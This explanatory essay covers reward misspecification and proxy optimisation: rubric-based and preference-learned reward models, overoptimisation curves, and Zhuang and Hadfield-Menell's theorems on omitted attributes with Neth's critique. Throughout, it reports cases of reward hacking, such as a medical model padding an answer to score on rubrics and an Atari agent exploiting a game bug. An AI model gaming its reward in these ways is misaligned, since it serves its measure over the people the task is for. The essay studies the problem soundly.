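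Newer models have not made the list much longer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, use one head for overall preference and others for HelpSteer2's attributes. *Pragma-VL* (2026) describes a reward model for systems that handle images and text, with one head for helpfulness, one for harmlessness and a small network that combines them. *IntelliAsk* (2026) uses specialised heads to score questions about research papers. Old lists also persist, because anyone who reuses a dataset inherits its choice of attributes. *ORBIT* (2026), for instance, tests a method for controlling a language model's behaviour on three of the attributes that HelpSteer named in 2023.

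### A rubric for each prompt

Rubrics let the attributes change with the task, so a question about a fever can have criteria that would make no sense for a poem. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics that score each dimension on a scale from "atomic" ones that reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Human experts write some rubrics, language models write others, and some developers combine the two.

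To turn a rubric into a reward, a second language model acts as a judge and marks each criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, give the usual formula:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ.

The weight of criterion k is wₖ, and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. The reward is therefore the share of available points the answer earns.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a language model, trained on medical rubrics, that received the message "My baby has a fever". It replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the criteria that physicians had written for the case, which were not part of its training. One of these was that the answer should not bury the referral to medical care in a long text. An invented rubric for the same message shows how such an answer could earn a high reward:

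| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says a feverish baby under three months needs a doctor at once | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Asks for the baby's age and temperature | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Explains how to keep the baby hydrated | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Is well organised | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.6** | **0.5** | **1.0** |

Answer A leaves out the most important advice but still outscores Answer B, which is short and correct, because its points for easy criteria make up for the omission. Suppose Answer C mentions the doctor only after 2,000 characters and also recommends a scan that the baby does not need. It would still earn full marks, because no criterion covers either fault. Rubrics can include penalties, which have negative weights and are left out of the denominator in the standard formula. A 3-point penalty for unnecessary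 scans would reduce Answer C's reward to 0.7, but only if the rubric's writer had thought of unnecessary scans.

Real rubrics have the same weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a test in which researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3 points, less than the change of about one point from rewording an answer without altering its meaning. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, while naming a concrete item without analysing it added 7.3.

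Writing specific criteria for every prompt takes a lot of work. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians helped create it. Yang and colleagues note that keeping every criterion specific is difficult in large training sets, so generic ones such as "uses clear language" recur across many prompts. A list with dozens of criteria may therefore still cover little of what matters for a particular prompt.

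### Overall judgement

The fourth way does without a list. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a reward model learns a score that explains their choices. The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the model sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

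P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores give each option a 50% probability of being chosen, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring option 88%. Training minimises the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the option the rater chose. If the model gave A an 88% chance, the penalty is 0.13 if the rater chose A and 2.13 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the scores more strongly when the penalty is larger.

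The main argument for having raters compare answers is that they respond to qualities they could not have named in advance. Someone may dislike an answer because it is condescending, even if the rating form doesn't mention condescension. In principle, a single comparison can reflect every attribute the rater notices and cares about. Knox and colleagues similarly note that older reward-learning methods find only the weights of attributes someone has already chosen, while a neural network that works from raw data could avoid that choice.

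The method still omits whatever raters don't notice or don't care about. If they judge the cleaning robot's work from photographs of the office, and the shards of the vase lie behind a desk, the reward model cannot learn from the photographs that broken vases are bad. Nor can it learn that scratched walls are bad if raters see the scratches but don't care about them, even though the owner of the building does. Even without a written list of attributes, someone still decides who the raters are, what they see and how long they look.

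Comparisons also can't reveal how much an attribute matters if it never varies. If the true score is a weighted sum of attributes, r = Σ wᵢaᵢ, then the difference in score between answers A and B is Σ wᵢ(aᵢ(A) − aᵢ(B)), and any attribute with the same value in both drops out. If the vase is intact in every photograph, the comparisons contain no information about what an intact vase is worth, however observant the raters are.

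In HelpSteer2, raters' overall helpfulness scores followed correctness closely, but their correlation was only 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. HelpSteer2 concludes that verbosity had little influence on the raters. That may be right, but the correlation would also be near zero if raters disliked both overly long and overly short answers.

A single score is also harder to interpret than a list. To find out why an answer scored well, researchers have to look inside the network. *reward-lens* (2026) presents software that traces how a reward model's preference forms from layer to layer.

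### Overoptimised reward models

A learned score can also fail because the reward model has learned people's preferences imperfectly. Leo Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Asking people to judge every output would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score at first rose with the proxy score, then peaked and declined while the proxy score kept improving.

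Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that more recent methods could still fail in this way when the prompts differed from those used to train the reward model. With ODIN, the method that separates length from quality, the gold score fell during reinforcement learning. Another method, GRM, did well in that test, but its gold score fell when they generated up to 405 answers to a prompt and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. Their own model, which adds attribute heads, held up better in both tests.

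Yang and colleagues observed the same curve with rubrics in 2026. They trained a language model on medical rubrics with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from a different developer graded the model's answers to HealthBench's hard questions. The stronger judge's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's scores rose to 72%.

These experiments do not measure omission directly. In Gao and colleagues' work, the proxy fell short of the gold model because it had learned from a limited number of that model's judgements, not because anyone had removed an attribute. In the rubric experiment, both judges marked the same criteria, so the gap between them reflects bad measurement. If people care about a quality that neither the rubrics nor the gold model captured, it could deteriorate without affecting either curve. The total loss to people could therefore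 exceed the gap between the two scores.

### Why attributes go unlisted

Some attributes are missing because they are hard to measure. Knox and colleagues tried to define a few for driving and had trouble with each. Passengers can be frightened when a driver brakes late, even if the car was never in danger, so a record of collisions misses part of their experience. Surveys could capture it, but people's reports are unreliable and a questionnaire after every ride would be a nuisance. Breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time or prison, and there is no obvious way to compare these on a single scale. Even progress is hard to measure well. A car that always stops halfway has the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others, but the researchers would much rather use the second.

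Other attributes are missing because the designer did not foresee the situation in which they would matter. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out that designers check that a reward works in the training scenarios they have thought of, but the system later meets new ones, such as a type of terrain the designer never considered. They therefore propose treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a complete definition of it. It is also hard to guess which scenarios will cause trouble. In an experiment in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a simulated car crashed on a nearly empty road with only two other vehicles, a scene that would count as easy by a simple measure of difficulty.

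People also leave out what they take for granted. An employer tells a new cleaner where the vacuum is but doesn't mention that the vases shouldn't be smashed, because any cleaner already knows that. A reward function has none of that knowledge built in. Chen and colleagues call rubrics that try to capture what users expect but never state "implicit-expectation" rubrics.

Overall judgement helps with each of these to a different degree. A passenger can say which of two rides felt better without defining comfort. Comparisons help with an unforeseen situation only if they happen to include something like it. Expectations that people take for granted are the hardest to capture this way, because ordinary behaviour nearly always meets them. Raters who compare the work of competent cleaners rarely see a broken vase, so the reward model learns little about vases until a trained robot starts breaking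 them and raters see the results.

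## The theorem on omitted attributes

In *Of Myths and Moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the solution. Writers on AI risk still quote this claim, which is stronger than saying that omitted attributes go unrewarded. A robot that earns nothing for an intact vase might still walk around it by chance. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* makes clear that he was worried about machines making very good decisions by a measure that didn't quite match human values, not about machines becoming conscious.

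Russell offered no proof, and the word "often" leaves open when the claim holds. One possible reason for it comes from linear programming, where the objective is a weighted sum and the limits on the variables form a region with flat sides. If such a problem has a best solution, at least one lies at a corner of the region. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes too far in treating this as making Russell's remark certain for such problems. Suppose a and b can each take any value from 0 to 1 independently, and only a earns reward. Every solution with a = 1 then scores the same, so b can stay at 0.5. Changing b helps the system earn more reward only if b limits a.

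*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises a different doubt about Russell's claim. Its author thinks the claim is likely to hold where the system drives its listed variables to values that would not occur naturally, but finds it less obvious where those variables need only reach plausible values. A heating system, for instance, can keep a room at 20 degrees without sacrificing everything else in the house.

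In *Value is Fragile* (2009), published five years before Russell's remark, Eliezer Yudkowsky considered how much people lose when one value is missing. His best-known example is a mind with almost every human value except boredom, which would find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. He also imagined a mind that sought the feeling of having helped a friend without caring whether it had helped anyone, and another that made real discoveries but had no consciousness to enjoy them with (he was unsure whether this was possible). "A single blow and all value shatters," Yudkowsky wrote, although he added that only some omissions would be so destructive. He did not defend this claim in full, and said that the defence relied on three quarters of his earlier posts on the blog Overcoming Bias.

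Russell's claim is about what value an omitted variable ends up with, and Yudkowsky's is about how much that matters. A proof has to address both claims, because a system could push an attribute to its worst value without doing much harm if people cared little about it or if its worst value was not very bad.

### A world with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned the informal claim into a theorem by assuming that the attributes trade off against each other. Their example is a recommender system, the software that selects which posts or videos a user sees. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. They represent a state of the world as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute, so here L = 4.

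True utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises. For the recommender it is simply the sum,

U(s) = s_A + s_B + s_C + s_D,

with the letters A to D standing for revenue, quality, diversity and well-being.

The attributes draw on the same limited resources, such as the user's attention and the space on the screen. A constraint function C measures how much of those resources a state requires, and a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. This function also rises with every attribute, so having more of anything uses up more of what is available. For the recommender,

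C(s) = s_A² + s_B² + s_C² + s_D² − 100,

which means that the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Finally, each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, the lowest value it can take.

The designers give the robot (the paper's term for any AI agent) a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. In the example, revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include revenue and quality and leave out diversity and well-being. Their proxy rises with each attribute it includes.

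The robot then changes the world continuously, passing only through possible states. It eventually brings the proxy to its highest possible value, or raises it without limit if it has none. The model places no other restriction on the robot, including on how it searches.

### Why an omitted attribute falls to its floor

Theorem 1 covers the case in which the state of the world eventually settles at some point s*. For any continuous, strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, every omitted attribute k then ends at its floor:

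s*ₖ = bₖ.

Suppose the recommender has settled in a state where diversity is above its floor. Lowering diversity by a small amount ε frees some of the shared resource, because C increases with every attribute. Because C is continuous, the freed resource is enough to raise ad revenue by some small amount δ. The new state is therefore possible, and its proxy is higher because revenue counts towards the proxy and diversity does not. A recommender that maximises the proxy would not have settled in the old state. The same argument applies to any omitted attribute that is still above its floor.

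This argument does not depend on true utility, so the omitted attribute falls however much people value it. As with the vase, the robot is indifferent. It lowers diversity because diversity takes up attention that could go to advertisements.

An extreme value in Russell's remark could be very high or very low, but in this theorem it is always the minimum, because the model defines every attribute as a good that uses resources. A bad thing such as pollution has to be included with its sign reversed, as clean air. An attribute that people want in moderation, such as the length of an answer, has to be included as closeness to the right length. The assumption about C then means that getting closer to the right length always uses resources needed elsewhere, which may or may not be true.

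Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not find Theorem 1 surprising, and they point out that the final state may not be bad. If diversity were worth very little, giving up all of it for revenue could be a good trade. Showing that people end up worse off requires an assumption about what they value.

### The recommender in numbers

In the paper, the recommender starts with a random or chronological ranking, which provides plenty of diversity and well-being. The arithmetic is easier if all four attributes start at 4. Their total is then 16 and their squares add up to 64, which leaves slack in the constraint. Suppose the proxy is the sum of revenue and quality, and the robot raises the two equally.

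| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Slack used up | 5.8 | 4 | 11.7 | 19.7 |
| Trading | 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| Trading | 6.8 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Trading | 7.0 | 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot improves revenue and quality without reducing diversity or well-being, as its designers hoped. True utility reaches 19.7, close to the maximum of 20 (5 for each attribute). After that, the robot can raise the proxy only by taking resources from diversity and well-being. In the last step, it gives up one unit of each, worth 2 points of true utility, to add only 0.14 points to the proxy.

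This pattern holds whichever two attributes the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example with every possible pair, and in each case the system eventually left people worse off than at the start.

How bad the final state is depends on how the attributes combine. If true utility were the product of the four attributes instead of their sum, the robot would take the same path, since its proxy would not change, but true utility would begin at 256, rise to 544 and end at 0. Yudkowsky had this kind of loss in mind. With the sum, people who lose all diversity and all well-being still keep about 70% of the best possible total.

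The loss in this example cannot grow beyond what the table shows. The table sets a floor of zero for every attribute, but lower floors would not change the outcome. The square of −3 is as large as the square of 3, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The sum of squares therefore satisfies the model's assumption about C only while no attribute is negative. If the recommender starts in a poor state, there is no overall loss. When every attribute starts at 3, the total rises from 12 to 14.1, and people end up better off despite losing all diversity and well-being.

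### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the conditions for a guaranteed loss of any size. It uses the term "u-costly" for a problem in which a robot that brings the proxy to its maximum always ends with true utility at u or below. (If the proxy approaches its maximum only from time to time, the definition requires that true utility keeps falling back to u or lower.) According to the theorem, the following two statements are equivalent:

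1. For every number u, the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact.
2. For every number u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on J < L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that the problem is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

The set in the first statement contains the states that are both possible and acceptable, where "acceptable" means worth at least u. A set of this kind is compact if it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. The boundary takes care of itself because U and C are continuous. The real requirement is that no attribute can rise or fall forever while the state remains possible and acceptable. (Later philosophical work questions whether this is the right condition.)

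In the second statement, which is the warning, u is the utility of any chosen outcome, however terrible. If even one omitted attribute can fall far enough, a robot that fully optimises the proxy will reduce utility to u or lower.

A smaller example shows the effect of the floor. Let a be a listed attribute and b an omitted one, and let them share 10 units of a resource, so that a + b ≤ 10. Suppose the true utility is

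U = (1 − 2⁻ᵃ) + (1 − 2⁻ᵇ).

Each extra unit of an attribute halves its distance from a maximum contribution of 1, and each unit lost doubles that distance. Negative values stand for active harm. The best state has a = b = 5 and is worth 1.94. The robot is rewarded only through a, so it pushes b to the floor:

| Floor of b | Final value of a | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| −5 | 15 | −30 |
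| −10 | 20 | −1,022 |

Increasing a can add at most about 0.03 to its initial contribution, but the losses from b have no limit.

The proof that compactness leads to this result starts with a level u, such as 0. Because the acceptable states form a bounded set, b has a lowest value among them, here just above −1. If the floor of b is set below that value, b is still above its floor in the acceptable state with the highest proxy, so the robot can lower b slightly and raise a, as in Theorem 1. The new state has a higher proxy than any acceptable state, so it must be unacceptable. A robot that maximises the proxy therefore ends up in a state worse than u.

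For the other direction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that the set is not compact for some u. Some attribute can then increase or decrease without limit while true utility stays at u or higher. They construct an incomplete proxy that rewards this change, listing only that attribute if it increases and all the others if it decreases. The robot can follow this path, pushing the proxy as high as it will go, and still keep returning to states worth at least u.

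Without compactness, an incomplete proxy may do no harm. If the constraint is still a + b ≤ 10 but true utility is the linear function a + b, the robot can lower b to −1,000 and raise a to 1,010, and utility remains 10. Theorem 1 holds because b falls to its minimum, but nobody is worse off. If each unit of b were worth 2 instead of 1, the same final state would have a utility of −990. Some proxies can therefore do unlimited damage even when the set is not compact, but compactness guarantees that every incomplete proxy can.

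In the second statement, B depends on u, so a worse outcome may require a lower floor. If the floors are fixed, true utility cannot drop below its value when every attribute is at its floor. The office vase can only break once, which limits that loss to 30 points, but a person's health or a community's trust can deteriorate much further. People can become arbitrarily worse off from any starting point, as the paper's introduction describes, only if some omitted attribute can fall as far as the argument needs. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), an earlier version of the proofs, named compactness as the key criterion, and the later text adds the low floor as a second.

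### Sensitivity and diminishing returns

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition in more familiar terms. They define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

The top of the fraction is the utility people gain from a small increase in the attribute, and the bottom is the amount of resource the increase uses. Sensitivity is therefore the utility gained for each unit of resource moved into the attribute, or lost for each unit moved out.

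In the recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1/(2sᵢ). All four attributes begin at 4, with a sensitivity of 0.125. When revenue and quality have risen to 7 and the other two have dropped to 1, the sensitivities are 0.07 and 0.5 respectively. Each unit of resource the robot moves is then worth about seven times as much in the attribute it came from as in the one it goes to. People would gain from moving it back, but that would not increase the proxy reward. In the best state, every attribute has a sensitivity of 0.1, so moving resources in either direction gains nothing.

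Proposition 1 lists three conditions that together guarantee compactness:

- The sensitivity of each attribute never increases as the attribute grows, and tends towards zero.
- U and C are additively separable, meaning that each is a sum of terms with one attribute per term. The value of more diversity, for example, cannot depend on how much revenue there is.
- Raising any attribute by one unit always uses at least some minimum amount of resource.

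The first condition combines two ideas from economics. Either the tenth unit of something is worth less to people than the first, or it takes more resources to produce. The proof then deals with a world that moves forever in one direction. If every attribute rises, the resources run out. So at least one attribute must fall while others rise, and those that rise become less and less sensitive. Past some point, each unit of resource moved from falling attributes to rising ones reduces total utility by at least a fixed amount. Because of the third condition, an attribute that falls forever releases an unlimited quantity of resource, so the losses add up without limit.

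The example with a and b meets all three conditions. The recommender fails the third, because changing an attribute uses almost no resource when its value is near zero, but its set of acceptable states is still compact. The conditions are therefore sufficient for compactness but not necessary.

### What the proofs assume

Diminishing returns are common enough that the first condition will often be plausible. The rest of the model is more demanding:

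| Assumption | What it does in the proofs |
|---|---|
| Every attribute uses the shared resource | Lowering an omitted attribute always makes room for a listed one |
| The proxy rises with every listed attribute, with no point at which more stops counting | The robot always has a use for the room it gains |
| The robot can exchange small amounts of any attribute for any other | The robot can actually make the trade |
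| The robot optimises the proxy completely | It continues past the point where the trade becomes a bad one |
| The proxy stays the same throughout | Nobody steps in when true utility starts to fall |
| Acceptable states form a compact set (Theorem 2 only) | Pushing any attribute far enough becomes unacceptable |
| Some omitted attribute has a low enough floor (Theorem 2 only) | The robot can reach the unacceptable states |

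A proxy with a setpoint, a target level beyond which any increase adds no reward, violates the second assumption. A heating system that has reached its 20 degrees gains nothing by taking more from elsewhere. Stopping training early violates the fourth, and in the recommender example, stopping at the right moment would have preserved nearly all the available value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relax the fifth by letting people replace the proxy as the robot works. They also study a robot that leaves unlisted attributes unchanged.

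NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, has published four anonymous reviews of it. None of the reviewers found an error in the proofs. One praised the paper for formalising Russell's remark and mainly criticised the proposed remedies. The other three were more critical of the model itself.

The most detailed objection was that the results follow almost entirely from the assumptions. The reviewer pointed to the requirement that utility and resource use rise with every attribute, and called additive separability "an incredibly strong assumption". The reviewer argued that Theorem 2, put plainly, is close to a truism: going arbitrarily far must do arbitrary harm unless there is a way to go arbitrarily far without doing it. This reviewer wanted a simpler paper, with linear utility and a convex set of possible states (one without dents or holes),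 and raised the score after the authors agreed to move in that direction. The recommender example has this simpler form, but the theorems kept their more general functions.

Another reviewer also thought it obvious that a utility function with missing attributes could lead to large losses, and asked how the model related to reinforcement learning or to established models of human choice. That question is still fair, because the robot in the model adjusts attributes directly, whereas a real system learns a policy from limited data and may never discover that it can gain by sacrificing the missing attribute. But a short proof can still be useful. Russell wrote "often" without saying which cases to worry about. The theorems give people questions to ask about a particular system, such as whether the missing attribute competes with the listed ones and how far it could fall.

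The last reviewer rejected the whole setup because it assumes an AI agent that can do almost anything. The reviewer wrote in 2020 that engineers build agents for specific tasks and test each objective before relying on it. This objection is much weaker now that developers train a single language model to write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs. A general-purpose system has many more ways to trade one attribute for another than a robot that can only vacuum.

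The same reviewer doubted that a fixed list of numbers, combined into a single total, could represent human preferences. People may have no settled view of how much community well-being a dollar of revenue is worth, and then there may be no function U whose fall would count as the loss. This is a serious difficulty for Theorem 2, which is about the value of U, but it does not affect the proof of Theorem 1, which never uses U. Under the other assumptions, community well-being would still drop to its floor, even if people could not agree on a number for how bad that was.

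## When an omission does harm and when it does not

An omitted attribute can fall to its floor and still leave people better off, as it did when the recommender started from a poor state. Neth, a philosopher, asks when losing the attribute amounts to harm. His example has two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can fall below 0. True utility is x + y, and a state is possible only if

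2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of either attribute therefore uses twice as much of the shared resource as the unit before it. The best possible state has about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy counts only happiness. A system that maximises this proxy ends with no beauty and 4.25 units of happiness, wherever it starts. The total drops from 6 to 4.25 if the system starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2).

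### Two objections to the theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's compactness condition holds from both starting points, so it cannot explain why only one of them ends in harm. Their second theorem guarantees harm only if the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough, and here beauty cannot fall below 0. If the minimum were −2, the system that started at (2, 2) would finish with a total of 2.30; if it were −5, the total would be −0.68. Any minimum below about −0.26 would turn the system's small gain into a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this requirement, so the objection limits where the theorem applies but does not refute it.

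Neth also argues that compactness excludes too much, because no utility function with a lower limit can satisfy it. Suppose that no state is worth less than −100. Then the set of states that meet the resource constraint and are worth at least −100 includes every state that meets the constraint. Lowering an attribute always saves resources, so attributes in this set can fall without limit, and the set is not compact.

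But people can be harmed even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by applying the function σ(x + y) = 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾) to the total, which maps every value to between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. The system behaves exactly as before, and starting from (3, 3), true utility still falls from 0.998 to 0.986. Compactness may be the right condition for arbitrarily large losses, which a bounded utility function rules out by definition, but it is the wrong condition for ordinary harm.

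### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Minimal Balance, one of Neth's two proposed replacements, requires that at least one omitted attribute be above its floor in every possible state with the highest true utility. By the first theorem, a system that settles at the proxy's maximum leaves every omitted attribute at its floor, so it never settles in a state with the highest true utility.

Minimal Balance can fail when an omitted attribute takes a lot of resource and adds little utility. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy omits x. A given amount of x now takes eight times as much resource as the same amount of y, and each unit is worth half as much. With floors at zero, the best state has no x, and a system that maximises y alone will reach it. The omission therefore loses no utility, even though Compactness holds.

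Neth explains why Minimal Balance should usually hold by comparing the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed budget, with the omitted attributes as the people who were not invited. He finds it plausible that the best division would give at least one of the uninvited people part of the budget.

People can end up better off even when Minimal Balance holds, as in the happiness and beauty example starting from (2, 2), where the total rises. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is now above its floor, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. When it holds, a system that settles at the proxy's maximum leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. In the example, the best state without beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2).

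Neth gives the example of a university department that counts publications. The department might gain by publishing more papers of slightly less significance. But if the papers had no significance, it would be worse off than it is now, however many it published.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The theorem shows that the attribute reaches its minimum, and the condition stipulates that this is worse than the present. But people can judge whether the condition holds without a formula for utility, because they only have to rank states from better to worse. Minimal Balance requires even less, since they only have to identify the best states.

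Actual Balance is also not necessary for harm, because people may be able to tolerate losing any one unlisted attribute but not all of them. The recommender's four attributes each start at 4, for a total of 16. If diversity alone fell to zero, the other three could rise to 5.77 each, for a total of 17.3, so a world without diversity need not be worse than the present. The same is true of well-being. But the recommender reduces both to zero, and the total falls to 14.1.

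### Measuring the loss

Neth defines two measures of what a proxy costs. If s₀ is the starting state and s* the state that maximises the proxy, then

ideal proxy loss = max U(s) − U(s*),

actual proxy loss = U(s₀) − U(s*).

Ideal loss compares the outcome with the best possible state, and actual loss compares it with the starting point. For happiness and beauty they are as follows, assuming that the system uses up spare resources before it sacrifices any beauty:

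| Start | Utility at start | Highest utility on the way | Utility at end | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |

Ideal loss is the most utility worth giving up for better measurement. Discovering and maximising true utility would be worthwhile if it took less than 2.40 units. If several states tie for the highest proxy score, Neth suggests using the one with the lowest true utility.

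Neither measure shows how the total changes between the start and the end. From (2, 2), happiness can rise to 4 before the system has to give up any beauty, which brings the total to 6. The total then falls to 4.25. Measured by actual loss, the result is a small gain, although people have lost 1.75 units from the peak.

From (3, 3), the system passes through the same state, (4, 2), where the total is 6 again, so people are no worse off than at the start. By then, happiness has made 80% of its possible gain. All of the net harm comes from the last 20% of the proxy's gain. Neth's conditions concern the end of this process, and he acknowledges that they do not predict how soon the decline begins.

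Neth nevertheless sees a dilemma for decision theory, which advises people to maximise a utility function. A function broad enough to capture what they value is too complicated to write down, and one narrow enough to write down will eventually fail as a target. Obeying the axioms of rational choice does not help, because an agent that maximises a bad proxy obeys them too. He applies the argument to cost-benefit analysis, to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) and to policies that aim only at GDP. These applications go further than the model, because a government rarely has enough control to drive everything it fails to measure to its minimum, and Neth accepts that a lack of control can prevent the failure.

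### Attributes that compete and attributes that rise together

The harm in these examples depends on competition for a shared resource. If happiness and beauty had separate budgets, 2ˣ ≤ 10 and 2ʸ ≤ 10, a system starting at (3, 3) would raise happiness to 3.32 and gain nothing by lowering beauty. If beauty stayed at 3, the total would rise to 6.32. Similarly, a vase on a high shelf is safer than one on the direct path across the office, even though the robot's reward includes neither.

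An omitted attribute can improve along with the listed ones. Pan and colleagues trained agents on the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies. The proxy rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, and they collected points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Some agents, however, earned a high proxy reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on.

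A recommender might protect its users' well-being for a similar reason if unhappy users left and advertising revenue fell as a result. But it would protect well-being only to the point where further improvement stopped increasing revenue.

A correlation between two attributes does not protect either one once they compete. Neth points out that the first theorem requires the proxy to rise with the listed attributes but does not require people to value them. Suppose people care only about x, but the system maximises y because the two have always risen together. If x and y compete for a resource, the system will still push x to its minimum. Neth offers this as one explanation of why correlations disappear under optimisation.

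### Proxies that correlate under ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw and co-authors, makes the same point about learned policies. Its base policy is ordinary behaviour, such as human driving, and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in records of that behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This is Neth's actual loss, with ordinary behaviour as the starting point.

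The paper tested the definition in five settings, in all of which the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. Four of them allowed a comparison with training on the true reward itself. The figures below are true rewards, and higher is better:

| Setting | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
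| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The clearest case of omission is the pandemic simulation, where the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out the political damage the policy's decisions cause. In the traffic simulator, average speed is a good guide to commuting times as long as drivers behave normally. Drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the base policy's records contain little evidence of what happens when one does.

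*Correlated Proxies* also proves how much a policy can change before the proxy stops being a reliable guide. Measure each reward in units of its standard deviation under the base policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. For each action, we divide the new policy's probability of taking it by the base policy's. χ² is the average of these ratios over the actions the new policy takes, minus 1. If the new policy keeps only half of the base policy's behaviour and does everything in that half twice as often, χ² is 1. If it keeps only a tenth and does everything in that tenth ten times as often, χ² is 9.

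With a correlation of 0.8, the formula guarantees true improvement only if the proxy improves by more than 0.6 standard deviations in the first case and more than 1.8 in the second. It guarantees nothing if the new policy does something the base policy never did.

Penalising this kind of departure during training brought the pandemic result to −10.68, slightly better than the base policy. But the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of the penalty, which designers with only a proxy could not do.

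### How the choice of policies matters

A designer might instead look for a proxy that is safe under any amount of optimisation, which Skalse and colleagues call unhackable. In their example, a robot can clean a house with three rooms worth 1 point each. Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy was safe, but only because the robot could either clean each room or leave it, which limited it to eight policies.

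The same omission becomes hackable if the robot can behave randomly. One policy might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The first earns 1 point on the proxy and the second earns 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9.

This happens because the value of a policy is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in situation s, with later occasions counting for less. Start from a policy that can change slightly in every direction. All the policies that tie with it on the proxy form a flat surface, as do all those that tie with it on the true reward. If the two surfaces cross, the space between them contains policies that score higher on one reward and lower on the other. Unless one reward is constant, unhackability therefore requires the surfaces to coincide and the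 rankings to match.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same result holds even if we consider only the policies within a fixed margin of the best proxy score, however narrow that margin is. It also holds if we consider only the policies that are nearly but not completely deterministic.

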